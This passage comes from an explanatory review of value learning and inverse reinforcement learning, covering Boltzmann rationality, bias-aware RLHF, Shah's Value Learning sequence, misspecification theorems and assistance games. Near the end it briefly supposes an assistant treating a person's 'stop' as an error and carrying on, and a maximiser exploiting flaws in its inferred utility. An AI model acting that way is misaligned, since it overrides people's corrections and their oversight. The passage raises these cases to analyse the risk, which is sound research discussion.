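When the viewer's average regret shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best option by predicting whatever the viewer chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total regret of following these predictions exceeds the viewer's own by at most 1.

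The observer cannot also learn how much better that option is. For example, a viewer who always picks thrillers has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or like every genre equally.

Under Boltzmann rationality, mistakes supply this information, because people make small mistakes more often than large ones. If p(a) is the share of occasions on which the person chose option a, the observer can estimate its value as

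R(a) = (1/β) · (log p(a) − average of log p over all options) + a constant

Someone who picks cake 73 percent of the time and salad 27 percent values cake about 1 more than salad if β is 1, but about 0.5 more if β is 2, so the observer has to know β to tell how strong the preference is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the estimates improve as the person learns. If the person's total error after T choices grows in proportion to √T, the observer's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so four times as many choices roughly halve the average error. The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option, and it is weak when they choose some options very rarely.

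The paper is purely theoretical. It also excludes permanent bias by assumption, because the person's own estimates must converge to the truth.

### Errors that experience does not correct

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people who misperceive the results of their choices. In the model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown chance of success. The user follows Thompson sampling, drawing a success rate for each option from their current beliefs and choosing the option with the highest draw. An observer sees the choices but not the results or how the user perceives them.

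Suppose one recipe succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 20 percent. A user recognizes only 30 percent of successes and mistakes 80 percent of failures for successes. The better recipe then seems to work 50 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) and the worse one 70 percent, so the user comes to prefer the worse one. An unbiased user whose recipes really succeed 50 and 70 percent of the time behaves identically.

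Biechy and colleagues prove that such a match exists for every fixed distortion of this kind. An observer who does not know the true success rates cannot detect the bias, however long they watch. In simulations of up to 800 rounds, trained classifiers identified biased users with 50.0 percent accuracy, the same as guessing.

Intervention can reveal confirmation bias, which the paper models as a tendency to perceive failures as successes when expecting success. The observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user abandons it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. When the observer dictated the choices, 16 rounds were enough to distinguish the two types of user with 95 percent accuracy. When users chose freely, it took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced about 10 forced failures instead of 16. The theoretical guarantee for dictated choices was much looser, at 260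 rounds.

The same test can fail for fixed distortions. If a user sometimes misses successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures look the same to biased and unbiased users, so the test cannot distinguish them. Whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias is still unknown.

These results require an observer who knows how users learn and what form the bias would take, and who can control the outcomes. The model also assumes that every user wants success, so the only unknown is whether they perceive it correctly. That makes it closer to Assumption 2b than to the general problem of inferring what someone wants.

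The experiments used simulated users and a small language model, not people. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive in practice and that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They suggest studies in which participants consent, little is at stake, and the evidence against a user's belief is real.

### Errors that a language model can recognise

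Horter and colleagues work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers by applying the Boltzmann formula to their choices. If β is fixed and a majority of comparisons, say three out of four, favour a biased answer, the reward model scores that answer higher. The value of β affects only the size of the gap between the scores.

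Their remedy sets β for each comparison from a language-model judge's estimate D of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

For the larger dataset, k is 30 and θ is 0.4. A comparison with D = 0.3 then gets a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets about 0.05. Three comparisons with D = 0.5 start with a combined weight of about 0.14, so a single comparison with D = 0.3 can outweigh them.

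The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question. One test question describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. A rater who chooses correctly provides useful information, and lowering β for every such question would discard it. A version that considered only the question did no better than a fixed β in a test on the smaller dataset.

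The larger dataset covers 29 biases. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four, and trained a language model on the resulting rewards. The model gave the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training and about 1.7 percent after training with a fixed β. When the raters made five biased choices for every correct one, accuracy was still 53.5 percent. On the smaller dataset, the method's accuracy was 49.2 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for a fixed β. That test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

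The method depends on the judge's ability to recognise each bias. The gain over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, but was at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55 percent accurate. On the larger dataset, the researchers also reversed the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong, using 20 labelled examples of each bias that directly specify what counts as an error.

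Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences behind the ones they express, and they acknowledge that letting a language model overrule a person's stated choice risks paternalism. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. They also tuned and tested the method on questions with a correct or least biased answer, which ordinary ratings of chatbot answers often lack.

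## Is a nearly correct model of human error good enough, or should the aim change?

Methods that learn or assume human biases produce, at best, a nearly correct model of how people err. The first part of Shah's 2018 *Value Learning* sequence, a collection of posts by him and others, argues that this may not be good enough. It concerns ambitious value learning, which means inferring from human behaviour a utility function that is safe for a powerful AI to maximise. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including records of what people would do in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives, but most of the sequence's objections apply even under these assumptions.

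The argument has four premises:

1. An AI that is to outperform people must separate their aims from their mistakes.
2. Behaviour alone does not show which is which.
3. Any explicit model of human mistakes will be wrong in some respects.
4. A wrong model can lead an AI to a utility function that is dangerous to maximise.

The second premise is Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defends the first in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argues that nobody knows how to extract a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. More accurate prediction does not help, because a perfect model of someone's behaviour only allows an AI to imitate them. To do better, the AI needs a model of the person's mistakes, which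 determines what parts of their behaviour to discard. A simple model of mistakes may be adequate for driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that it would be adequate for designing a city.

The first premise applies only when the AI has to work out the aim from what people do. A chess program outplays people without any model of their mistakes because its programmers already know the aim. Shah adds that if safe methods stop at human performance, economic pressure will push people towards unsafe methods that go further.

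In support of the third premise, Christiano says that describing how people depart from rationality is probably no easier than describing all of human behaviour. For the fourth, Shah includes a post by the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small errors in how it represents the person's plan might bring its accuracy below 99 percent. An observer who chose the more accurate model would then be wrong about what the person wants.

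One remedy, which Steinhardt suggests in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, is to judge inferred values by how well they predict behaviour across many hypothetical situations. If the goal on day 100 disappeared, for example, a person who enjoyed the task would carry on and a person who wanted the goal would stop. This helps with any error that would show up in some possible action, but not with explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation, such as a planner and its negation.

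### Which errors are harmless?

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how large an error in the model must be to do damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model of behaviour ensures a mostly accurate reward function. If a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward function, the problem may be practically insurmountable.

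The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) used two standards of success. The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved the following for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality:

| What the observer gets wrong | Are the best policies still right? | Is the whole ranking still right? |
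|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The person is not Boltzmann-rational, but takes the best action most often | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| How much the person discounts later rewards | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Where actions lead | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Suppose three dishes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to someone who picks them 50, 25 and 25 percent of the time. An observer who infers worth from how often each dish is picked correctly identifies the best dish, but wrongly concludes that the other two are equally good. If the person usually gives in to temptation, the observer gets even the best dish wrong, because the person's most frequent choice is not their best one. An observer who assumes the person always chooses optimally cannot allow for any mistakes.

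These results do not distinguish small errors from large ones, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) introduced a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The paper proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, or in the observer's beliefs about where actions lead, can result in a distance of about 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. The discounting result matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

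In an example adapted from one of theirs, a walker can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a café on the way.

| Reward function | Reaching the café | Going home from the café | Value of the detour if a step's delay multiplies rewards by 0.90 | Value if it multiplies them by 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 905 | −1,000 | 5 | −5 |

Suppose A is the walker's true reward function and 0.91 their true discount factor, but the observer assumes 0.90. Both A and B then fit the walker's behaviour perfectly, so the observer may settle on B. If an AI later combines B with the correct discount factor, it will take the walker straight home. If it keeps using 0.90 in the same setting, it recommends the café and nobody notices the mistake. The error causes harm when the AI applies the reward function under new conditions, and being able to do that is the main reason for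 wanting a reward function rather than just a copy of the person's behaviour.

But function B is contrived, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis. A model fails their test if there is even one pair of reward functions like A and B. If the observer knew that going home from the café was worth between −10 and 10, the error in the discount factor could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible reward functions in this way to get around their results, but point out that the restricted set has to contain the true reward function.

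Another of their theorems implies that for Boltzmann rationality and any other model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, even a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. One reason is that a person who very slightly prefers cake to salad acts almost exactly like one who very slightly prefers salad. Their distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it treats the difference between them as a complete reversal. The theorem is less alarming than it first appears, because a reversal this slight would hardly matter to the person eating.

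The more recent *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result under a stronger assumption. It considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, or more or less random than the observer assumes. If some reward function close to the true one would explain the expert's behaviour, then given enough data, the inferred function performs about as well in new environments as the expert does. But the result doesn't guarantee doing better than the expert, and it doesn't cover biases that no nearby reward function would explain.

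Such biases are easy to construct. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then fitted a standard model that assumed full attention, adjusting its rewards, randomness and discount rate. No combination adequately captured the driver's behaviour.

In that case, the poor fit is at least a warning. A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that an AI capable of scientific research would notice such failures and keep revising its model until one fitted. This is a reasonable reply to the third premise when errors show up in behaviour, but it doesn't help in the café example, where the wrong model already fits perfectly.

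### Biased behaviour can reveal more

Although a misspecified model of human irrationality poses a threat, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrationality can make preferences easier to infer, provided the observer models it correctly.

In one simulation, a driver has to join a lane of traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars regardless of how much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot. An observer trying to infer the driver's reward function has to distinguish four equally likely candidates, which takes two bits of information. The observer gets about one bit from watching the short-sighted driver and almost none from watching the far-sighted one.

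The team also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. For seven of them, at least one degree of irrationality revealed more about the person's preferences than rational behaviour did. But when the observer wrongly modelled a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess.

A roughly correct model was often good enough. In many cases the observer did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption if it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It even did better when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. Steinhardt and Evans report a similar result for Alice, a simulated procrastinator with nine days to finish a task. After six days of delay, a model that treated her as rational apart from random noise gave a very high probability that she didn't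 care about the task. A model that included hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength never gave this a high probability.

These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems. In Chan and colleagues' random environments, the observer chose among only 64 reward functions, none with extreme values like those of function B. A nearly correct model can therefore suffice when the observer already knows roughly what people might want. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people, each with a single known bias, so their results don't show how accurate a model of a real person would have to be.

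### Can ambitious value learning be repaired?

Shah did not treat his argument as proof that ambitious value learning is impossible. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, he lists several ways to continue, because an inferred utility function might be good enough without being exactly right. One, learning the model of mistakes under weak assumptions, corresponds to the work of Shah and colleagues, and another, examining how the brain plans, corresponds to Armstrong's.

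Another option is to add assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences. For example, an AI could assume that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for cases where they don't, such as when someone says they want to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes. Shah was optimistic about this idea but knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. The rules would themselves be normative assumptions, because they would determine whether to treat the purchase as an error or the statement as insincere or mistaken.

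A commenter proposed asking people how they want to live while they work out their values, and learning their full utility function only from people living that way. Shah replied that this also assumes a model of human error, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want to live during that period, though he thought it better than most such models. The commenter answered that people are almost certainly wrong about how they want to live during that period too.

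An AI could also maximise less forcefully. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some distribution, such as the things a person might ordinarily do, by expected utility, and picks at random from the top few percent. If it picks from the top 10 percent, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was originally. So if one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, at most one in 100,000 of the AI's choices will be, however wrong its utility function is. But the AI will rarely do anything much better than the best things people already do, so this approach only partly achieves the aim in the first premise. The risk also adds up over many choices.

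### Why uncertainty is not enough

An AI could also keep many possible utility functions in mind and weight each by its probability. Shah argues that this does not solve the problem. Once the AI has taken in all the evidence, it will choose the action with the highest average utility across the remaining possibilities. That average is itself a single utility function:

Σ pᵢ · Uᵢ(a) = U_average(a)

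Here pᵢ is the probability that Uᵢ is the right function, and a is an action. Suppose an AI gives 60 percent probability to a function that scores cake 1 and salad 0, and 40 percent to the reverse. The weighted average is 0.6 for cake and 0.4 for salad, so the AI serves cake every time, just as it would if it were certain of the first function. If the probabilities come from a wrong model of human error, that mistake carries over into the average.

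The argument applies only when no more evidence is coming. Until then, uncertainty gives the AI a reason to ask questions. If asking reduces utility by 0.1 and the answer is reliable, asking first gives an average utility of 0.9, against 0.6 for serving cake straight away. Shah accepts that uncertainty is useful in other ways, and says most researchers do not expect it to make a utility function safe to maximise.

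### An assistant instead of a maximiser

Shah says in a comment that ambitious value learning is "probably not what we should be aiming for". The second part of his sequence re-examines the arguments for building AI around utility functions. The third covers narrow value learning, in which an AI learns what someone wants from it in a particular task. He favours instead an assistant that asks questions, defers to the person, and infers their preferences as it goes.

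Researchers formalise this as an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows. The AI starts with a range of possible reward functions and narrows it down from what the person does, says and corrects. Shah describes the person and the AI as jointly optimising expected utility, without the AI maximising an explicitly represented utility function.

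Such an assistant can help before it knows everything the person wants. It can also cope better with changing values, because it can keep asking as the person changes. Another commenter pointed out that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so there may be no complete and consistent utility function to learn. Shah agreed that if so, any plan in which an AI optimises expected utility for a person's "true" function is doomed, however it finds that function.

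This change of aim also affects how much the 2019 experiments matter. In a 2020 interview with Filan, Shah said he would not bet on the 2019 paper mattering for the alignment of advanced AI.

### Do modest aims avoid the problem?

Armstrong thinks changing the aim does not avoid the problem, because corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), low impact and similar methods all need a simplified version of the human utility function. For example, an AI designed to have little impact will still change some things, so it needs to know which changes matter to people, such as breaking a vase, and which do not, such as moving the air in a room.

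Deference raises the same difficulty. A commenter on Shah's post noted that an AI can't protect people's deliberation from manipulation unless it can tell manipulation from helpful discussion. The commenter thought an AI that could do this would nearly be able to help with the deliberation itself.

An assistance game also needs a model of the person. An answer to a question is behaviour, so the AI has to assume something about how answers relate to wishes. If it models the person as prone to error, it might even interpret "stop" as another mistake and carry on.

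Armstrong's argument shows that modest methods need some normative assumptions, but not that they need anything as complete as a utility function that is safe to maximise. An assistant that books a holiday needs to know that the traveller would object to an emptied bank account, but not how they would value every possible future. A powerful maximiser, however, needs a function that remains accurate even in strange situations, because it will search for whatever scores highest, including outcomes that score highly only because the function is wrong.

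Shah's alternative works best when people can notice a mistake and reverse it. If an assistant books the wrong hotel, the user will tell it the same day. If an assistant spends years redesigning a city, people may not recognise its errors until the buildings are up. The longer an AI works without supervision, and the less people understand its work, the more it depends on having inferred their wishes correctly at the start.

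*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further than Shah and rejects preferences as the target. It questions whether preferences capture human values, and argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility and that expected utility theory gives no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable. It proposes that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. Under such a standard, an AI tutor might refuse to write a student's essay, however much the student wanted it to.

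This reduces how much an AI has to infer from behaviour, because people can write standards down and argue about them openly. It also makes the normative assumptions visible to the people they affect. But the standards for many roles depend on what someone wants. A good assistant is supposed to help its user, so an AI in that role still has to decide whether a user who orders cake every day is enjoying it or failing to resist it.
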